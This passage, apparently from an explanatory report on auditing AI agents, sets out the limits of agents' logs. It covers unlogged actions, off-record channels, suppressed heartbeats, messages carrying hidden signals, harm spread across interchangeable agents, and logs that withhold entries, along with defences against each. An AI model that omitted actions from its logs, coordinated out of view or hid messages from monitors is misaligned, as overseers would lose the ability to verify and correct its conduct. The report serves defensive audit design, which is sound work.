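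The public cases cannot show how often such matching succeeds, because in each one somebody eventually connected the visits to an operator. Visits that nobody connects to an operator may never become public. If a platform admitted an agent under a customer's name and the agent's operator never reviewed the run, there would be two records of the visit but no reason to compare them.

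## What can an agent hide from a log that verifies?

If a booking site and a travel company never compare their records, an auditor may have only the company's log. Zhao's example of an agent that sends three emails but logs two is one case of a general result about what an auditor can conclude from that log alone.

### Why no reader of the log can confirm that it is complete

In Zhao's terms, a *world* is one possible history of a period, including the records it leaves. An auditor's rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant, and the rule uses only the agent's signed log. For any world in which the claim is true, there is a second world that differs only by one additional email, which was sent without a grant and which the agent's side left out of the log. As in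 the example, the two logs are identical, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.

Adding an unlogged email to any starting world leaves the log unchanged, so a sound rule that reads only this log can never return "supported". Even a company whose agent logged every email cannot prove it from the log. An outsider's checkpoint doesn't help, because it protects only written entries and the extra email has none.

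Like the example, the general proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that an independent writer's records are accurate and the agent's side can't tamper with them. It also assumes that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's owner, so it doesn't cover stolen or shared credentials. The impossibility result holds even if the agent's side can invent actions, since that would only make the agent harder to audit. The other assumptions matter once the auditor has a second record.

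An entry for the extra email in an independent gateway's log would distinguish the two worlds. If a complete grant log then held no matching grant, the claim would be false in every world that fits the records. Confirming the claim would still require good reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway.

The proof rules out certainty, but an auditor could still estimate how many actions go unlogged by giving the agent tasks with known actions and counting how many of those actions reach the log. This would measure accidental losses fairly well, but an operator who recognised the test tasks could log every action in them and still omit actions elsewhere.

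### Actions on channels that nobody records

Zhao advises operators to send every consequential action through a gateway that the agent does not control, and to have the gateway write the second record. The gateway is mandatory only if the network also blocks every other route out. Even then, according to Zhao, anyone who claims to log every external action cannot establish that no action bypassed all the recorded paths.

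A gateway also records nothing when an agent edits a file on its own computer or passes information to another agent through a shared folder. Sardianos and colleagues require a list of uncovered channels, but it can include only the ones the operator knows about.

Du and Chen measured how much such a channel can hide from Audita, their system for grading each party's responsibility for a harmful outcome. In simulated incidents, they moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel, which hid 0.157 of the responsibility from Audita. Across 1,200 trials, all of Audita's errors understated a party's responsibility.

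The researchers chose the 31 per cent themselves, so it does not measure how much real agents coordinate out of view. The result still affects how an auditor should word a finding of innocence. Du and Chen would clear a party only on the certified evidence, with a stated allowance for what it may have missed.

Checks can also miss something in a recorded channel if they compare only part of it. The checks in *Hearsay* missed the final test result for this reason.

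### The empty log

If a traveller's agent runs overnight and the log is empty in the morning, the owner cannot tell whether the agent found nothing worth booking or worked somewhere that produces no records. Figuera calls the second possibility a suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limit of Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive. An agent that avoids those services gets no receipts.

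Figuera's suggested remedy is to use heartbeats, as Agent Authenticator does. The agent's access token would name a few services, and each would publish a signed receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent had called it. If the heartbeats stopped during a session, the owner would know something had interrupted the record. But an operator might be able to block the heartbeats too. Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner as a partial fix, but has not built either version.

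What a heartbeat can show depends on which program sends it. In Ganesan's design, the program that holds the agent's keys sends the heartbeat, which shows that this program was running. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), the agent sends its own. The specification recommends sending it from the agent's main work loop, so the messages should stop if that work hangs. Each message should also carry a counter that the agent raises whenever it makes progress, and it may carry a short code such as "tool-call" or "waiting-input". These messages help a supervisor notice a stuck agent but not a dishonest one, which could report that it was waiting for input while doing something else.

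Missing heartbeats are also ambiguous. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies silence in groups of computers that must agree on a sequence of transactions. If computer A reports that it heard nothing from computer B, an outsider cannot tell whether B sent nothing or A is lying. Similarly, if a booking site reports no heartbeats from a travel company's recorder, either could be at fault.

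Vigil deals with this by checking which messages each computer received, and flagging a silent computer only when more than half of the group reports missing messages from it. In one worked setting with 31 computers, a dishonest computer can ignore ten honest ones without being flagged, but not eleven. A lower threshold would catch computers that ignore fewer others, but it would also flag honest computers because of ordinary network faults. When the network lost 2 per cent of messages, a threshold just above the number of dishonest computers that the system tolerates would have wrongly flagged 91.2 per cent of the honest ones. The majority threshold wrongly flagged 0.002 per cent. An agent's visit usually involves only two parties, so a majority test usually can't be used.

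The same loss rate makes it hard to set an alarm for a single recorder. A recorder that sends a heartbeat every minute sends 1,440 a day, and at 2 per cent loss about 29 of those go missing without any tampering. If losses are independent, three in a row go missing about once every three months (0.02³ × 1,438 ≈ 0.0115 times a day). An alarm set to go off after three misses in a row would rarely be false, but somebody could switch off the recorder for nearly three minutes without triggering it. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, which would make false alarms more common.

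An unbroken series of heartbeats shows that a recorder was working, but not that the agent was idle, because the agent may have acted where that recorder could not observe it.

### Messages whose meaning the log does not reveal

A log can hold every message that two agents exchanged without revealing what they communicated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that rules for overseeing agents assume that people can understand the agents' messages. It describes work by Motwani and colleagues on agents that hide signals in ordinary-looking messages. The log entries for such messages are genuine, complete and correctly signed.

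The amount of content a message can hide grows with its length. According to the survey, this amount is proportional to n × H for a message of n tokens, where H measures how unpredictable each token is, and several bits per token is typical. At three bits per token, a 100-token message could hide roughly 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of plain text.

One remedy is to have another program reword each message before delivery, which removes signals that depend on the exact wording but not those that depend on the meaning. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) reports that Motwani and colleagues bounded how much signal could survive perfect rewording, and that the bound depends on how many different meanings the agent could have expressed. The survey also describes agents that collude through true and harmless statements. They encode the signal in the order of the statements, where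 detectors built to find hidden text cannot catch it.

An auditor can instead look for agents whose behaviour is statistically related over time, as one framework in the survey does. The relationship may be innocent, since two agents that use the same model and read the same prices will often act alike.

A more direct test would need information that a log rarely holds. To find out whether an agent's messages reveal the traveller's spending limit, an auditor would compare the messages the agent sends when the limit is 250 euros with those it sends when the limit is 300. Someone who only watches the messages does not know the limit and sees only one of these cases. According to *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir constructed hidden conversations that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, an auditor who only observes cannot feasibly distinguish from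 honest ones, even if the auditor knows both agents' private information.

HANSARD, a recording architecture by Sardianos and colleagues, logs that a message passed between two agents without needing anyone to interpret it. It also stores an agent's explanation of its own reasoning but never counts this as evidence of what caused an event. An investigator can then ask whether the message affected what happened without knowing what it meant.

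Checking actions against grants also offers some protection. A hidden message does no harm at the booking site until an agent acts on it, and a booking of 2,400 euros exceeds a 300-euro limit whatever the agents discussed. But the check could miss a secret agreement between two hotels' agents on a minimum price, because every booking could still be within its grant.

Similarly, an approval entry can show that a signed-in person approved a particular email to a particular recipient, but Zhao points out that it cannot show what the person understood when approving it.

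### One act spread over many identities

Investigators often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular party's action, which lawyers call the but-for test. The test works badly when several agents could each have done the same thing, because removing any one of them changes little. Sardianos and colleagues use the term *attribution laundering* for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them appears decisive. This can happen even when each agent's log is complete and passes every check.

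A harmful act may also look harmless in each individual record. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that attacks divided among user accounts could take more than twice as many actions before being detected, and proposed monitoring that combines activity across accounts. A company can combine activity only from the accounts it can see, so an attack divided among several companies' services may still go undetected.

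HANSARD includes a measure intended to make such spreading visible. After an incident, investigators replay the recorded run with one agent's actions removed, and then with all the agents' actions removed. Let v(a) be the fall in the probability of harm when they remove agent a alone, and v(A) the fall when they remove the whole group A. The *synergy residual* is

ρ = (v(A) − the sum of v(a) over all agents) / v(A).

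Suppose four agents took part. Removing any one of them lowers the probability of harm by 0.05, and removing all four lowers it by 1. The individual effects add up to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so

ρ = (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8.

A value near 1 means the agents together produced a harm for which no single agent was necessary. The table compares this group with three other invented groups of four agents.

| How the agents produced the harm | Effect of removing each agent alone | Effect of removing all four | ρ |
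|---|---|---|---|
| The agents were nearly interchangeable | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One agent acted alone | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agents worked in a chain that any of them could have stopped | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −3 |
| One agent was essential, and any one of the other three had to help | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last group scores 0, the same as the group with a single culprit, although three of its agents shared a role and could have covered for one another. A score of 0 therefore does not rule out laundering. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others are not.

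The score compares the harm that investigators could avert by removing the whole group with the harm they could avert by removing one agent at a time. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the agents planned anything together. Engineers often run several copies of a program so that one can take over if another fails, and those copies would also score high. Nor does the score assign 80 per cent of the blame to the group and 20 per cent to its members, a reading that Sardianos and colleagues explicitly reject.

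The result also depends on what counts as one agent. If the four agents were copies that one operator ran, an investigator could treat them as a single party. Removing that party would lower the probability of harm by 1, and ρ would be 0, the score for a single culprit. Investigators can regroup agents this way when log entries name the operator or principal as well as the agent.

Nobody has tested the measure against incidents with known causes. To calculate it, investigators must repeat the run, which requires the model's version, its random settings and every tool response. If a company hosts the model and changes it without notice, investigators may have no valid way to estimate the effects. With 100 replays for each of the four agents, sampling error would give the 0.8 in the example a 95 per cent range of about 0.71 to 0.89, even if the joint effect of 1 were exact.

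HANSARD also has a quicker warning that needs no replay. As the agents work, it looks for consequential actions that no single earlier agent was needed for. Backup copies trigger the same warning, so an uncalibrated threshold could give staff too many alerts or none.

Du and Chen's Audita instead grades each agent's responsibility by the smallest combination of causes that includes it. If two agents each issue a command that would have caused the harm alone, each gets a responsibility of one half. In the paper's simulated incidents, Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly. The exact calculation takes about a second for eight candidate causes and doubles with each further candidate, so 30 candidates would take about seven weeks. It would be impractical for the attack on Hugging Face if every agent were a candidate, since roughly 700 took part.

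A group can also use its own genuine messages to make an innocent agent look like the decisive cause of harm. In 600 simulated incidents, insiders with valid keys arranged events so that a rule-following agent became a real cause of the harm, and every message passed its checks. Audita gave that agent the maximum causal grade each time but never found it culpable, because it finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own signed conduct broke a registered rule. This protection works only if someone wrote suitable rules before the incident.

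### A log that returns only some of its entries

An owner who wants every receipt for an agent has to ask the log for them. If the log returns ten out of twenty, each of the ten can have a valid signature and inclusion proof. The proofs show that those receipts are in the log, but not that the log has returned all the matching ones. Figuera calls this the retrieval gap and describes three ways it can arise:

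- The log's operator, or a search service in front of the log, withholds a matching entry.
- The log contains the entry, but its search index does not cover the field that the owner is searching.
- The owner searches one log while the receipt is in another.

Sello's reference log, Sigstore Rekor, does not currently index arbitrary fields in a receipt's header, so searching it for one agent's token may require additional software.

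A dishonest log can also answer queries from an old copy of itself. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the web's certificate logs, finds that a corrupt log can hide an entry this way even from an honest monitor. The monitor would then blame neither the company that issued the certificate nor the log. Readers who insisted on a recent checkpoint with witnesses' signatures could reject an old copy, but they would still need to know that a search of the current copy was complete.

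Figuera suggests authenticated query results as one remedy. The log would sign a statement that the returned entries are the only matches as of a particular log size. The statement alone would not reveal an omission, but if someone later found a missing entry by other means, the signature would be evidence against the log. The labelled tree branches in Crosby and Wallach's design would let the owner check the result immediately, but only if the log's designers had built in the right labels.

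The owner could also download the whole log and search it without the operator's help. Each Sello receipt takes 467 bytes, so a log of 100 million receipts would need about 47 gigabytes, excluding proofs. That would be easier for a company to handle than for a traveller checking one hotel booking.

A service could send each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner would search them all. A dishonest log could then hide a receipt only if every other log hid it too. This takes more storage and leaves more copies of the receipt's visible labels. The owner still couldn't find a receipt that the service never sent.

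Signed promises to include an entry, such as a certificate log's timestamps, can also expose a log that leaves entries out. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes how someone who holds such a timestamp can prove that the log omitted the certificate, without revealing the certificate itself. If the entries are in time order and the timestamp falls between two neighbouring entries, the certificate is missing. The holder can also publish a hash that lets others recognise the timestamp if they encounter it.

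A booking site could likewise keep the log's acknowledgement of each receipt and show it to the traveller in a dispute. If the entry were missing from the log, the acknowledgement would reveal the omission. The method fails if the site throws the acknowledgement away or sides with the travel company.

### A recorder that colludes with the agent

A second record adds little if the same people control both records. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, with a hash-chained log and a program that verifies it. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program, and could rewrite the log so that it still passes verification. The system can check the log against a hash and an entry count stored elsewhere, but it does not provide that storage.

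Using records from different organisations makes collusion harder, but the organisations have to agree to keep and share evidence before an incident, because a later investigation can't recover records that nobody kept.

Figuera's partial remedy for false receipts is to compare receipts from several services. This works only if at least one of those services is honest. If the agent dealt only with a dishonest site and no money changed hands, there might be no honest service to contradict that site's receipts.

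Recorders with different names may still be under the same control. For example, three recorders that run on one cloud provider may all depend on the same administrator. An auditor therefore needs to know who owns each recorder, who hosts it and who can change its files.

### Expired and lost logs

A log that was complete when the agent left may be incomplete by the time an investigator asks for it. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the security centre of a large internet company, found missing log data in 11.4 per cent of cases. Software had filtered or merged entries to save space, devices were hard to collect logs from, or attackers had erased evidence. The cases were ordinary computer attacks, and the sample favoured those that the company's existing tool had handled badly, so the rate may not apply to agents' logs.

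Retention limits also kept analysts from tracing where some attacks had come from. These attacks set off alerts repeatedly, and analysts could see what was happening, but by the time they investigated, the company had deleted the entries from when the attacks began.

Investigators can sometimes fill a gap from surviving entries. SherAgent, an AI system built by Li and colleagues, uses file names and commands to connect events when the entry between them is missing. In three trials on 125 cases with missing data, it found the attack's entry point in 110 to 113 cases. It also claimed success in two or three of another 25 cases that nobody could solve from the logs. The company's earlier AI tool claimed success in 17 to 22 of those 25, but the researchers had chosen those cases because that tool had claimed to solve them before. Reconstructed events should not be counted as recorded ones, even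 though they may be right.

Longer retention would preserve more evidence but use more storage and reduce privacy. Copies at different organisations help if the organisations do not all delete them on the same schedule.

Du and Chen deleted evidence in 450 simulated tests to see how well Audita's widened ranges of responsibility cope with such losses. The true value was always within the widened range, and Audita identified who wrote every missing message because other records still referred to it. But if a company deletes a message, its delivery receipt and every reply that cites it on the same day, an investigator may have only the published hash of the whole batch, which does not show who wrote the message or what it did.
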